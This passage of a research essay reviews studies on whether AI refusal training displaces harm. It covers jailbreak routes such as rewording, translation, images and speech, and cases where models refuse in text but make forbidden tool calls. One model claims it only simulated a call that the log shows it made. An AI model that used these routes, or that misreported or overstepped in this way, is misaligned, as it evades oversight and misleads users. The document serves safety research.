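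In a much larger trial in Colombia, by contrast, crime seemed to move to nearby streets, especially property crime. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which was run with the city of Bogotá. In 2016 the city selected 1,919 streets with security problems and assigned them at random to extra police patrols, better city services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. For eight months, the streets with extra patrols received about 77 minutes of police time a day on top of the usual 92. The trial found no meaningful reduction in crime overall, and its confidence intervals appear to rule out a total fall of more than 2%.

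The estimates behind this result come from the working version of the paper (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019). The measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, but the total for the city rose by about 800, or 2%. Nearby streets had only about one extra crime per 90 streets over the eight months, so a study of a few dozen streets would have been too small to detect the increase.

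The estimates are also very uncertain. A 90% confidence interval for the overall rise of 800 crimes includes zero. If the treated streets lost only 100 crimes while other streets gained 900, most of the gain can't be crime that moved, unless offenders who moved committed many more crimes than before. Some of the gain is probably noise. The trial does show that the measures did not produce a large overall fall in crime.

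Property and violent crime also seem to have responded differently. With direct and nearby effects combined, reported property crimes rose by 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a person who steals for money still wants money when a police officer is on the corner, while a person in a rage may calm down and never commit the assault.

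That explanation agrees with the rational-choice account, and it means the trade-off in the trial may be worth making, since a city might accept several more thefts if there were one fewer killing. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* also counts displacement as benign when it spreads crime from a few repeat victims over many people, as a rise of one crime per 90 streets might do.

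### What the studies could have missed

Researchers can miss displaced crime if they look in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Blattman and colleagues note that some earlier studies covered only one or two blocks around the treated streets, and that others checked after the extra policing had ended. The median study of intensive policing had fewer than 30 treated locations. They think the earlier evidence, taken together, almost certainly does not rule out large increases in crime nearby.

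Defenders of the reviews can reply that offenders usually stay close to places they know, so the nearby streets are the right place to look for displacement. The 2014 review also found no significant displacement across much larger areas. But small increases are hard to detect in a large area, so these results don't fully answer the objection. Research on crimes with stronger or more persistent motives has found movement over longer distances. Blattman and colleagues cite a study from Mexico in which drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased.

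Some offenders may also switch to crimes that police records miss. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges this, giving internet fraud and shoplifting as examples, and says that published figures may undercount displacement as a result. Surveys can partly address the problem. In Bogotá, the researchers surveyed roughly 24,000 residents about crimes they had not reported, and found no sign that the extra policing had changed how people reported crime. That makes the police figures more credible, but the survey would not detect a burglar who had switched to defrauding people in another country. Police records can also miss diffusion, because some of the crimes prevented would have gone unreported.

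In a short study, a temporary effect can also look like a lasting one. In 1965, New York more than doubled its subway police and put officers on every train and in every station from eight in the evening until four in the morning. Robberies fell sharply by day as well as by night, a clear diffusion of benefits. After about eight months the daytime benefit faded, and daytime robberies rose much faster than those at night, perhaps because offenders had learned when the officers were there. A user who tests a chatbot could learn far sooner which requests it refuses.

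### Online, where switching is cheap

Online crime is a closer comparison for language models than burglary, because the customer of an illegal website needs only the address of another site to switch, while a burglar who moves has to get to know a new neighbourhood. Researchers have measured some online crime in detail.

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, to customers such as gamers who want to knock opponents out of an online game. In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of all booters operating at the time. In May 2023, American authorities seized 13 more addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had shut before.

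Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, tracked the sellers, their visitors and the attacks. After the first seizures, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours, and most used an address almost identical to the old one. After the second, all 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours. The median time between registering a new address and having a working site fell from eight hours to two. But 23 of the original 48 never returned, and some of their operators said they were leaving the business.

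The returning sites had 80–90% less traffic than the sites they replaced. Among about 653,000 internet addresses that visited seized sites, three quarters visited only one, which suggests that many customers did not know of an alternative or did not bother to look for one. However, these records cover only seized sites and police-run decoys, so they leave out anyone who went straight to a booter that was still open.

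Worldwide attack volume fell by 20–40% after the first seizures but still returned to its earlier level within about six weeks. In one set of records, from decoy servers that log attacks, the weekly count dropped from about 45,000 to 25,000 and later rose above its old level. The second round of seizures had no clear effect. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the season may partly explain even the first fall.

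This looks like almost complete displacement after a short delay, but it is unclear who caused the recovery. Since the returning booters had lost most of their visitors, many attacks must have come from elsewhere. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the business, or that customers found other services and methods. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, did not grow unusually fast. The recovery in the booters' own figures came from smaller sites. If those sites' customers were new, this would be offender replacement, not displacement.

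Police have also tried to make switching less attractive. Around the time of the first seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency ran fake booters, which let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law. Customers looking for a replacement could no longer be sure that the next site was real. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months. Vu and colleagues found that users of a hacking forum were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier, though the researchers cannot say how much of this change the fake sites caused.

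An earlier campaign to reduce demand had a longer effect than either round of seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought search advertisements that warned people in Britain that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

Banning an online community may also displace behaviour, because its members can usually regroup elsewhere. Reddit, a discussion site made up of user-run communities, has closed many of them for breaking its rules. *The Great Ban* (2024), a study of one mass closure, summarises earlier research in which some members moved to other Reddit communities and doubled their posting there. Users who moved to newly created platforms became significantly less active overall. When Twitter banned several prominent users,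 their supporters generally posted less and used less abusive language, but a minority became much more active and more abusive.

A smaller community may therefore be more hostile. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compared two banned Reddit communities with their successors on Voat, a similar site with looser rules, and found much more toxic language on Voat. Some of the change also came back to Reddit. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) found that users active on both Reddit and fringe sites behaved worse on Reddit after their Reddit communities had closed. In the most affected case, average toxicity among all the users studied rose by more than half.

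It is hard to say whether such a ban reduces harm overall. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation* (2020) studied two banned communities whose members posted more per person after moving. It raises the question of whether halving the number of posts would be desirable if each user became 10% more toxic. By simple multiplication, total toxicity would fall by 45%. But according to the study, researchers don't know how closely toxic language tracks real-world harm, and a few dedicated members might do more damage than the many who left.

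Where people go depends on what they already know, as it does for burglars. In August 2022, internet companies began to cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum that organised harassment. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu et al., 2023) found that activity moved to the forum's own channels on the messaging service Telegram, with no significant change at a rival forum, Lolcow Farm. It also reports that Kiwi Farms itself recovered after a few months.

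Displaced users also need a destination that is ready to receive them. When Reddit banned a community devoted to mocking fat people in 2015, Voat was very small and had no active community for the banned users to join. By 2018, when Reddit banned communities devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory, Voat had grown and already had several QAnon communities. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) argues that the state of the receiving platform may affect the outcome as much as the people who arrive there. The two bans alone can't settle this, because the banned communities also differed in their beliefs.

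## The same request in other words, languages and media

When Reddit closed a community, its members had to find another site that would accept them. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can stay in the same conversation and reword the request, translate it, put it in a picture or say it aloud. These changes of method work only if the chatbot does not also refuse the new form.

Most studies compare wordings, languages and media only after the training, so they can show that compliance differs between them but not how the training changed it in each. The few that also measured compliance before the training mostly found diffusion, meaning that compliance fell in the untrained forms too.

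### Why a refusal may not carry over

*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed an early explanation called mismatched generalisation. The examples that teach a model to refuse are much less varied than the text it first learns from, so it can understand some requests that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse. In one example, Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, refused a request in plain English but complied when the same request was written in a text encoding meant for computers. *Jailbroken* also warned that the problem might be worse in larger models, which understand more forms of request, unless developers widened the safety training to match.

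A model trained on a narrow set of harmful requests may also learn to react to the alarming words and ways of asking that those requests tend to share, instead of to the harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models had partly learned to refuse a way of asking. The study removed the openly harmful words from harmful training examples and examined the wording that remained. In the models' internal activity, the harmless requests they wrongly refused were closer to this remaining wording than the harmless requests they accepted.

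Single words can also push a model towards refusal, and *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how strongly each word in a model's vocabulary does so. Safety tests can hide this dependence on wording because, as Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering*, the best-known test sets overuse alarming words.

Refusals also vary little in their wording. Zhang and colleagues gave two models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of the answers to harmless requests, but in over 20% of the answers to harmful ones. One of the models, Llama-3-8B, began half of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot provide information".

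They then trained a model to answer harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or with a response written for each request. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence equally quickly. Within about 100 training steps it reproduced either almost perfectly, even for harmful requests it had not seen in training. So it could recognise new harmful requests well enough to give a stock answer. But these requests came from the same collection as the training examples, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would recognise harmful requests in Swahili or in a photograph.

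### Rewording

To test rewording, researchers keep the aim of a request constant and change its phrasing. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tested 10,000 paraphrases of harmless requests and found that models would accept one phrasing and refuse a close paraphrase. Because the requests were harmless, these inconsistencies did no damage beyond annoying users.

Ordinary rewording of harmful requests seems to make only a small difference to compliance. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested seven models on two paraphrases of each harmful request in two test sets. One set contains requests that already come in a misleading frame, which a paraphrase changes. On this set, all seven models complied more often with the paraphrases, by at most 3.7 percentage points. The other set consists of short, direct requests, which a paraphrase mostly restates,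 and paraphrasing them did not raise compliance.

The details in a request mattered more than its phrasing. Neuwinger and colleagues also kept the wording of each request fixed and varied the specific thing it named, such as a substance or a piece of software. Many requests got harmful answers with some details and refusals with others. An evaluator who tried only one version of each request would have missed about half of those that could succeed.

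These are coverage gaps, since nobody measured the same paraphrases before the models learned to refuse. Studies of defences against deliberate disguises come closer to a before-and-after test, because they compare a defended model with the original. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested whether developers who have seen only a few examples of a new type of disguise can also block its variants. Every defence it tested reduced the success of unseen variants. This is diffusion, although the variants were closely related to the disguises the developers had seen. However, the defended models generally refused harmless requests more often than the original did.

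Later work tried to protect models against disguises less similar to those used in training. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained models to reason about the steps that make up a disguise, so that they might recognise the same steps in new combinations. Attacks of the types used in training then succeeded less than 5% of the time. The models also resisted four types they had not seen, most strongly where these were related to the training types.

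*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with a separate program that screens requests. The program could catch an unseen type of attack very well if its training data included another type from the same family. Retraining it to add a new type takes only seconds, so developers could cover a new family quickly once someone has discovered it.

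### Translation

Translating a request keeps its meaning but changes its words, including the alarming ones. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from China, and found that it complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba and 92% in Tajik.

Such figures depend heavily on how researchers measure compliance. Three studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in Yoruba. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reported a compliance rate of 82.9%, while Neuwinger and colleagues found 20.4%. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put the same 75 requests to the model in English and five other languages, including Yoruba. It found no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight (at most 11%) in each of the other languages.

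The studies used different requests and graders, and probably different definitions of failure. The highest figure seems to include any answer that is not a refusal. A model that barely knows Yoruba may give a confused answer that neither refuses nor helps anyone do harm. The share of answers that are harmful is a more useful measure of displacement.

AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Britain and elsewhere have also tested for a language gap, with more human checking than most researchers can afford. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that they put the same requests to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with over 6,000 new translations. People reviewed the answers, and their verdicts overrode the AI grader's.

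Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. The order was reversed on privacy, where English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below it for the other.

An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so some of the gap may reflect poor command of a language rather than weak refusals. The institutes tested only two models and ran most tests only once. Their human reviewers disagreed with the AI grader on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15% of those in Telugu, often because the grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. This grading problem affects many other studies.

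English is the safest language for some models but not for others. In one of Neuwinger and colleagues' test sets, Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model from an American institute, complied with none of the original English requests and 13.7% of the translations. Llama-3.3-70B complied more often in English, with 13% of the originals and 5.3% of the translations. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared ten languages and found that English was the safest for open models but among the least safe for Claude Sonnet. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) found that requests in other languages do not consistently lead to more misuse when the model works as an agent.

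Translating a request also leaves its local references unchanged. Neuwinger and colleagues made versions that named groups, events or institutions from the culture of each language. Overall, these were no more likely to succeed than plain translations, and most models refused them more often. But when the researchers held the wording fixed, about 45% of the requests that succeeded in only one of the two versions succeeded only with the local names. A developer who fixed every failure found by translation alone would therefore still miss some.

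These comparisons show where gaps exist after training. To measure the effect of training, Neuwinger and colleagues further trained three models that their developers had already taught to refuse, using refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, and then tested them in 60. The table gives the share of translated harmful requests that each model carried out before and after this further training, averaged over the 43 training languages other than English and the 16 languages not used in training.

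| Model | Languages in the training | Languages outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2%, then 1.1% | 11.0%, then 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3%, then 2.8% | 15.1%, then 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0%, then 2.0% | 16.0%, then 2.1% |

Compliance in the untrained languages fell almost to the level of the trained ones, a clear diffusion of benefits. The researchers did not train a control model without the refusals. However, about three quarters of the training signal came from ordinary instructions, and the researchers had removed any answers to these that opened with a refusal, so this part of the training is unlikely to have caused the fall. Compliance also fell by a large amount in the two models that were checked with two other AI graders.

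Improvement varied across the languages in these averages. Apertus improved far more in Bosnian, from 10.1% to 0.9%, than in Zulu, from 12.4% to 9.7%. The training included Croatian and Serbian, which are very close to Bosnian, but only more distant relatives of Zulu.

Compliance fell in 176 of the 177 combinations of model and language. The exception is Olmo in Amharic, where it rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Only this result looks like displacement, but Amharic was among the trained languages, so harm did not simply move to an untrained one. Olmo's Amharic may at first have been too poor for its answers to be harmful, and training on ordinary instructions may have improved it. Training a control model on only those instructions could test this.

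Some of the benefit may also come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. Olmo refused 2.7% of harmless requests outside English before the training and 19.8% after it. The true increase may be smaller, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked. But Apertus refused fewer harmless requests after the training, and it still complied less often with harmful ones in all 59 languages.

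A stricter test is to train in one language only. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, began with two Llama models that other people had modified to remove refusals, so both complied with most harmful requests. They then used 2,889 English examples to train both models to refuse.

In the smaller model, compliance in English fell from 74.7% to 0.9%. Average compliance across six less widely used European languages, including Polish, Slovak and Latvian, fell from 59% to 3.3%, although the training included no examples in any of them. This drop was about three quarters as large as the drop in English. More compliance remained in the larger model. Its compliance in Slovenian fell from 73.3% to 19.8%, while training in all 12 of the study's languages reduced it to 1.5%.

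Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough to make a model safe in other languages. Some harmful compliance did remain in their results, but the training removed most of it. They also trained twelve versions of the smaller model, each in a single language, and tested each version in all twelve. Compliance fell in all 132 pairings of a training language with a different test language. The version trained in Latvian did worst overall, but even it complied with only 35% of harmful requests in English, less than half the original rate.

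The spread of refusals to other languages may partly be a recovery of earlier training, because refusals that someone has removed may be easier to restore than to teach from scratch. The smaller model also began to answer in English much more often when users wrote in German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian. An English refusal to a harmful request in Czech is still a refusal, but the switch to English makes the model worse for everyone else who writes in Czech.

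The effect of training against toxic language also carries over to other languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that models trained to prefer non-toxic English text wrote less toxic text in 17 languages. *Breaking mBad!* (2025) found that supervised training on examples of better answers can also reduce toxicity across languages. In one of its models, toxicity fell in every language tested, although the quality of the text suffered.

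Diffusion can also be uneven enough to look like displacement. *LSR* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on human preferences cut harmful output by about 45% in widely used languages but only about 20% in less widely used ones. Suppose that before training, a model gave harmful answers to half of the harmful requests in both groups of languages. After training, it would do so for 27.5% in the first group and 40% in the second. Harm would have fallen in both groups, but a gap of 12.5 points would have opened between them.

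### Images

Developers built many of the models that accept images by adding vision to an existing text model. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared such models with the text models inside them, using 20,531 toxic images and written descriptions of the same content. The models resisted toxic text about as well as they had before they gained vision, but could hardly resist the same content in images. This is a coverage gap, because the developers added image input after the safety training, which had never covered images.

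More recent tests find smaller gaps. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) presented harmful instructions in 13 areas as pictures of the words instead of typed text. Three open models gave harmful answers to the pictures more often than to the text, by an average of 11.6 percentage points. The requests were otherwise identical, so the change of medium caused the difference.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) separately varied a typed request and the image accompanying it in ten models, and found that refusal depended mainly on the typed words. Five of the models refused more than 90% of openly harmful requests, whatever the image. One of the exceptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refused 90.7% of these requests without an image and 76.9% with a harmful image. In about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it referred to the image first.

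The same study also paired a neutral typed question with an image containing the harmful content. Models refused 61% to 100% of the time when the image contained harmful words, but 10% to 93% of the time when it was a harmful picture. Refusals seem to carry over better to words in an image than to what an image depicts. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that refusal of the same request depended on whether an image was attached, even an irrelevant one.

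Training on text can nevertheless protect a model against attacks that include images. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) took models that accept images and used text alone to make them unlearn harmful answers. Unlearning is a form of training that makes a model less able or less likely to produce a chosen kind of output. The success rate of attacks fell below 8%, and in some cases to nearly 2%, both for text and for text combined with images. Adding images to the training brought no further benefit and could take six times as much computing.

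Chakraborty and colleagues had expected this because such models convert every input into the form their language model uses. If harmful text and harmful images end up in the same place, training that changes what happens there should affect both.

Training on images protects against text attacks less well than training on text protects against image attacks, contrary to what that explanation would suggest. In the tests in *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), attacks through images succeeded only 0.4% of the time after unlearning with text, but attacks through text succeeded 13.9% of the time after unlearning with images. Text is therefore the better choice for a developer who can train in only one medium, at least for models of this kind. According to the same study, unlearning often produces only shallow safety, so a low success rate on a standard set of attacks may not last.

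### Speech

The evidence on speech is less consistent. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same requests as text and as speech. The models refused openly harmful requests about as often in both, but they were often worse at protecting secrets, such as account numbers, in speech.

Other comparisons found that some models refuse harmful requests less often in speech than in text. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 1% of harmful requests in text and 5% in speech. For a weaker model, Typhoon-audio, the figures were 56% and 80%. Tone of voice also made a difference, even when the words were the same. Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 6.9% of requests in a neutral voice and 3% in an angry one.

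*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found only small differences in toxicity between answers to speech and answers to text. One model gave more toxic answers to speech, and the other to text.

Most of these tests use synthetic voices. For *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers reading harmful or stereotyped statements in five languages and tested eight models. The models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of the requests in English and 10% in the other four languages, and did worse when the harmful content was spoken. But in the spoken version, the volunteer read out the harmful part and typed a short question about it, while in the written version the whole request was text and the recording contained only silence or noise. Splitting a request might itself make it harder to recognise as harmful, so the difference may not be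 due to speech alone.

Savoldi and colleagues also separated refusals from answers that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. GPT-realtime-2, an OpenAI model, was the safest of the eight, but 9.9% of its answers were of this second kind. If a later version understands speech better but refuses at the same rate, it may give more harmful answers. Someone comparing the two versions could mistake the increase for displacement caused by any safety training done in between.

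Speech can also make a request harmful even when its words are harmless. A model can safely tell an adult how to change a ceiling light, but it should not give a small child the same instructions. Wang and colleagues found that leading models could usually tell that a speaker was a child if asked directly, and responded well if the text identified the speaker as a child. But the models often failed to adapt their responses when the voice was the only sign. Training on text alone could not fully cover this case, because the text of the request contains nothing to refuse.

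None of these studies measured speech models before and after refusal training, so it is unclear whether training in text reduces harm in speech, as it seems to do for images.

### What predicts whether a refusal will spread

Refusals seem to spread further when a model represents two forms of a request similarly. The average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, called the refusal direction, largely controls whether the model refuses. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found the same direction in languages where a model refuses reliably. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that in languages where models refuse unreliably, harmful requests had little connection to the representation of harm that the models had learned in English.

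This evidence is correlational, as that study acknowledges. Languages that share a representation with English also tend to have more training text, so either the shared representation or the extra text could explain why refusals spread. The 2024 study of toxic language found a related correlation, with English training helping more in languages where the model was better at matching English sentences with their translations. Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that refusals spread more easily between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

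An experiment that changes the shared representation is stronger evidence. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identified the internal pathways, shared across several languages, that models use to recognise harm, and aimed the training at them. This worked better than a version restricted to widely used languages, and the models did not refuse many more harmless requests.

These findings complicate the idea of mismatched generalisation, which implies that a model becomes more vulnerable as it understands more forms of request. A model that understands a language better may be able to do more in it, but may also be better at applying the refusals it learned in English. The risk may be greatest when a model knows a language well enough to give useful help but not well enough to recognise harm. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* found that models were generally less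 safe in languages where they were less accurate, which suggests that for many models better understanding improves safety more than it weakens it.

The content of the training examples may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split the safe answers used in training into a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request was harmful. The stock refusal contributed significantly to false refusals, and models trained on the explanation alone relied less on surface cues.

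Refusals also seem to last better when they include explanations. Zhang and colleagues trained one model, Mistral-7B, with stock refusals and again with responses that explained the harm in each request. On a separate set of harmful requests, the first version gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time and the second 10.5%. After further training on ordinary material, these figures rose to 86.5% and 70.1%, so both versions lost most of their protection. The experiment tested how well refusals survive further training, not whether explanations help them spread to other languages or images.

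Some developers train a model to reason about safety before it answers, using examples of reasoning from a stronger model. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that models trained this way can learn the stronger model's pattern of reasoning and still have a coverage gap, because they keep unsafe behaviour from before the training.

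## Requests refused in text and carried out through tools

Translating a request or putting it in a picture changes a model's input, while giving the model tools lets it output commands as well as sentences.

### Why a refusal may stop at words

A language model generates tool calls the same way it generates sentences, piece by piece and with the same parameters. A call has a fixed format, usually the name of a tool followed by settings such as a patient's number. Refusal training makes the model more likely to apologise after a harmful request. If the training examples contain no tools, they don't teach the model to avoid harmful calls, and a model that makes such a call and then apologises is still responding as it was trained to.

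Until recently, many of the examples used to train models against harmful behaviour lacked tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all such training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was chat without tool calls.

Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that models produce text and tool calls through partly separate processes, so training one may not change the other. Their most suggestive evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which in some runs redacted personal details in its written answer but included them in a tool call.

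Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text could instead make it less likely to carry them out through tools, because both outputs depend on the same parameters. Similarly, training on text seems to protect models against attacks that use images.

### Refusing and acting in the same exchange

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field the model had four or five mock tools. Most users asked for data that the rules put off limits, some directly and some by trying to manipulate the model. The models were given one of three kinds of instructions: neutral, encouraging tool use, or "safety-reinforced", which told them to check that a request was authorised before calling a tool. In about 3,900 of the 17,420 usable runs,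 the user asked only for permitted data.

A program checked every tool call against fixed rules and separately looked for a refusal in the model's final message. A run is a GAP case if it meets both of these conditions:

- the final message contains a refusal and no protected data
- the model attempted at least one forbidden tool call

A case counts only if the model refuses the request in text and makes the forbidden tool call in the same run. If a model refuses half of all requests in text and makes forbidden calls for half, these may be the same requests or entirely different ones, and we cannot tell which from the two rates alone.

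Even under the safety-reinforced instructions, 219 of the roughly 4,500 harmful runs (about 5%) were GAP cases. All six models produced some. Almost half came from law, where words like "privilege" and "confidentiality" readily trigger a written refusal.

The rate is much higher as a share of refusals. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. Claude attempted one in 7% of its refusals. Under the safety-reinforced instructions, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

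GAP cases are a minority of the failures. Under neutral instructions, Claude attempted a forbidden call in 20% of the harmful runs, and the other five models did so in 67% to 79%, mostly without refusing. A model that never refuses would have a GAP rate of zero, so the rate measures how far we can trust a refusal, not how safe the model is.

Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude's better result mainly to tool avoidance. Claude made no tool call in 74% of the runs. When it did use a tool, it attempted a forbidden call about three quarters of the time, not much less often than the other models. Making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, so these figures don't show whether Claude was being cautious or was generally reluctant to use tools. Another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, does seem cautious, since Nawal and colleagues found that it called a web tool for 95% of harmless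 requests and 21% of harmful ones.

Claude's failures also suggest that recognising harm does not always stop a model from acting. In one run, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to go along. It then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would determine whether the user had permission. Claude noted the risk and acted anyway in 87% of its failures, according to a rough keyword count.

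The GAP figures are harder to interpret because the final message comes after the tool calls. A model might look up some data, see that it is sensitive and then refuse to pass it on. In about three quarters of the 219 cases, the model made only one forbidden call, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Such a refusal keeps the data from the user, but it does not undo a call that has already sent a document or changed a record.

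Software blocked the forbidden tool calls in a third of the runs. Under neutral instructions, blocking reduced the share of runs in which protected data reached the written answer by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It did not detectably change the share of runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call, although the test could have missed a change smaller than 10 to 13 points.

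The models had no way to know about the block until the software rejected a forbidden call, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. A burglar, by contrast, may hear about new locks and stay at home. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether blocking deters a model that knows about it, or about what an agent does after its first denial.

### The same request with and without tools

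In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested models on the same requests with and without tools, in separate runs. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful, and grouped them in triples. Each triple contains a request in plain chat, the same request with tools, and a more pressing version with tools. They gave each of five open-weight models 384 harmful triples and used 20 fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls.

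Their main measure, conditioned divergence, leaves out every request that the model did not refuse in chat:

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools / all requests refused in chat

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools attached and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call for 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence is 52%. It also made unsafe calls for 59 (62%) of the 95 requests it had not refused. The last column of the table gives this second percentage for each model, calculated from the rates that Gupta and colleagues report.

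| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a refusal in chat | Unsafe call after no refusal in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

In all five models, requests refused in chat led to fewer unsafe tool calls than requests that weren't refused. A refusal in text is therefore some guide to what a model will do with tools, though a poor one. Some requests are probably more plainly harmful than others, which would produce this pattern even if a model's decisions about text and tools were separate.

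Conditioned divergence also gives a value for s, the chance that a refused request succeeds in the tool channel, which the earlier calculation of displacement by users needed. If 30% of the people whom Qwen3-14B refused in chat tried once more with tools, about 16% of all those refused would get an unsafe tool call. The 30% is the same invented figure used in that calculation.

Command-R's divergence is low, at 10%, partly because it seldom calls tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, against 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. A later version that used tools more readily might have a higher divergence even if its refusals stayed the same.

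The comparison changes the wording as well as the tools, because only the tool prompts mention a tool and ask the model to use it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Wording alone probably doesn't explain a figure like 52%. Neuwinger and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrases raised compliance by less than four points. Cartagena and Teixeira varied whether a request named the tool, which made a significant difference in only one of their six models (10 points, in GPT-5.2).

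The problem also does not arise in some runs, because the model refused and made the tool call in response to the same prompt. In one, Gemma refused to retrieve a privileged legal file and wrote that it had only simulated the tool call, but the log contains a real call.

Compared with neutral instructions, safety instructions reduced conditioned divergence in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

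### A weaker refusal signal

To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues also measured how far each request moved a model's internal activity along the refusal direction, which is the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless requests. A high score should predict a refusal.

The number for harmful requests dropped when tools were present in four of the five models, all except Llama. In all five, a lower number predicted an unsafe call. When one run with an unsafe call and one without were chosen at random, the run with the unsafe call had the lower number 76% to 86% of the time.

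To test whether a weak signal causes unsafe calls or only accompanies them, the researchers reset the signal in the tool runs to its value in chat. This removed 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command-R and 90% in Gemma. The Command-R and Gemma figures are each based on fewer than 40 unsafe calls.

In every model, most of these calls disappeared because the model made no call. Safer calls replaced more than a third of them in Qwen but very few in Gemma. When a model still called a tool, the call was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The refusal direction therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones.

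The weakened signal is therefore at most part of the explanation. The rest may lie in other directions or at other stages of processing, which changing one number would not restore. It is also doubtful that the direction means the same thing in every model. Removing it made Command-R, Mistral and Llama refuse less often in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often.

### What text training does to tool calls

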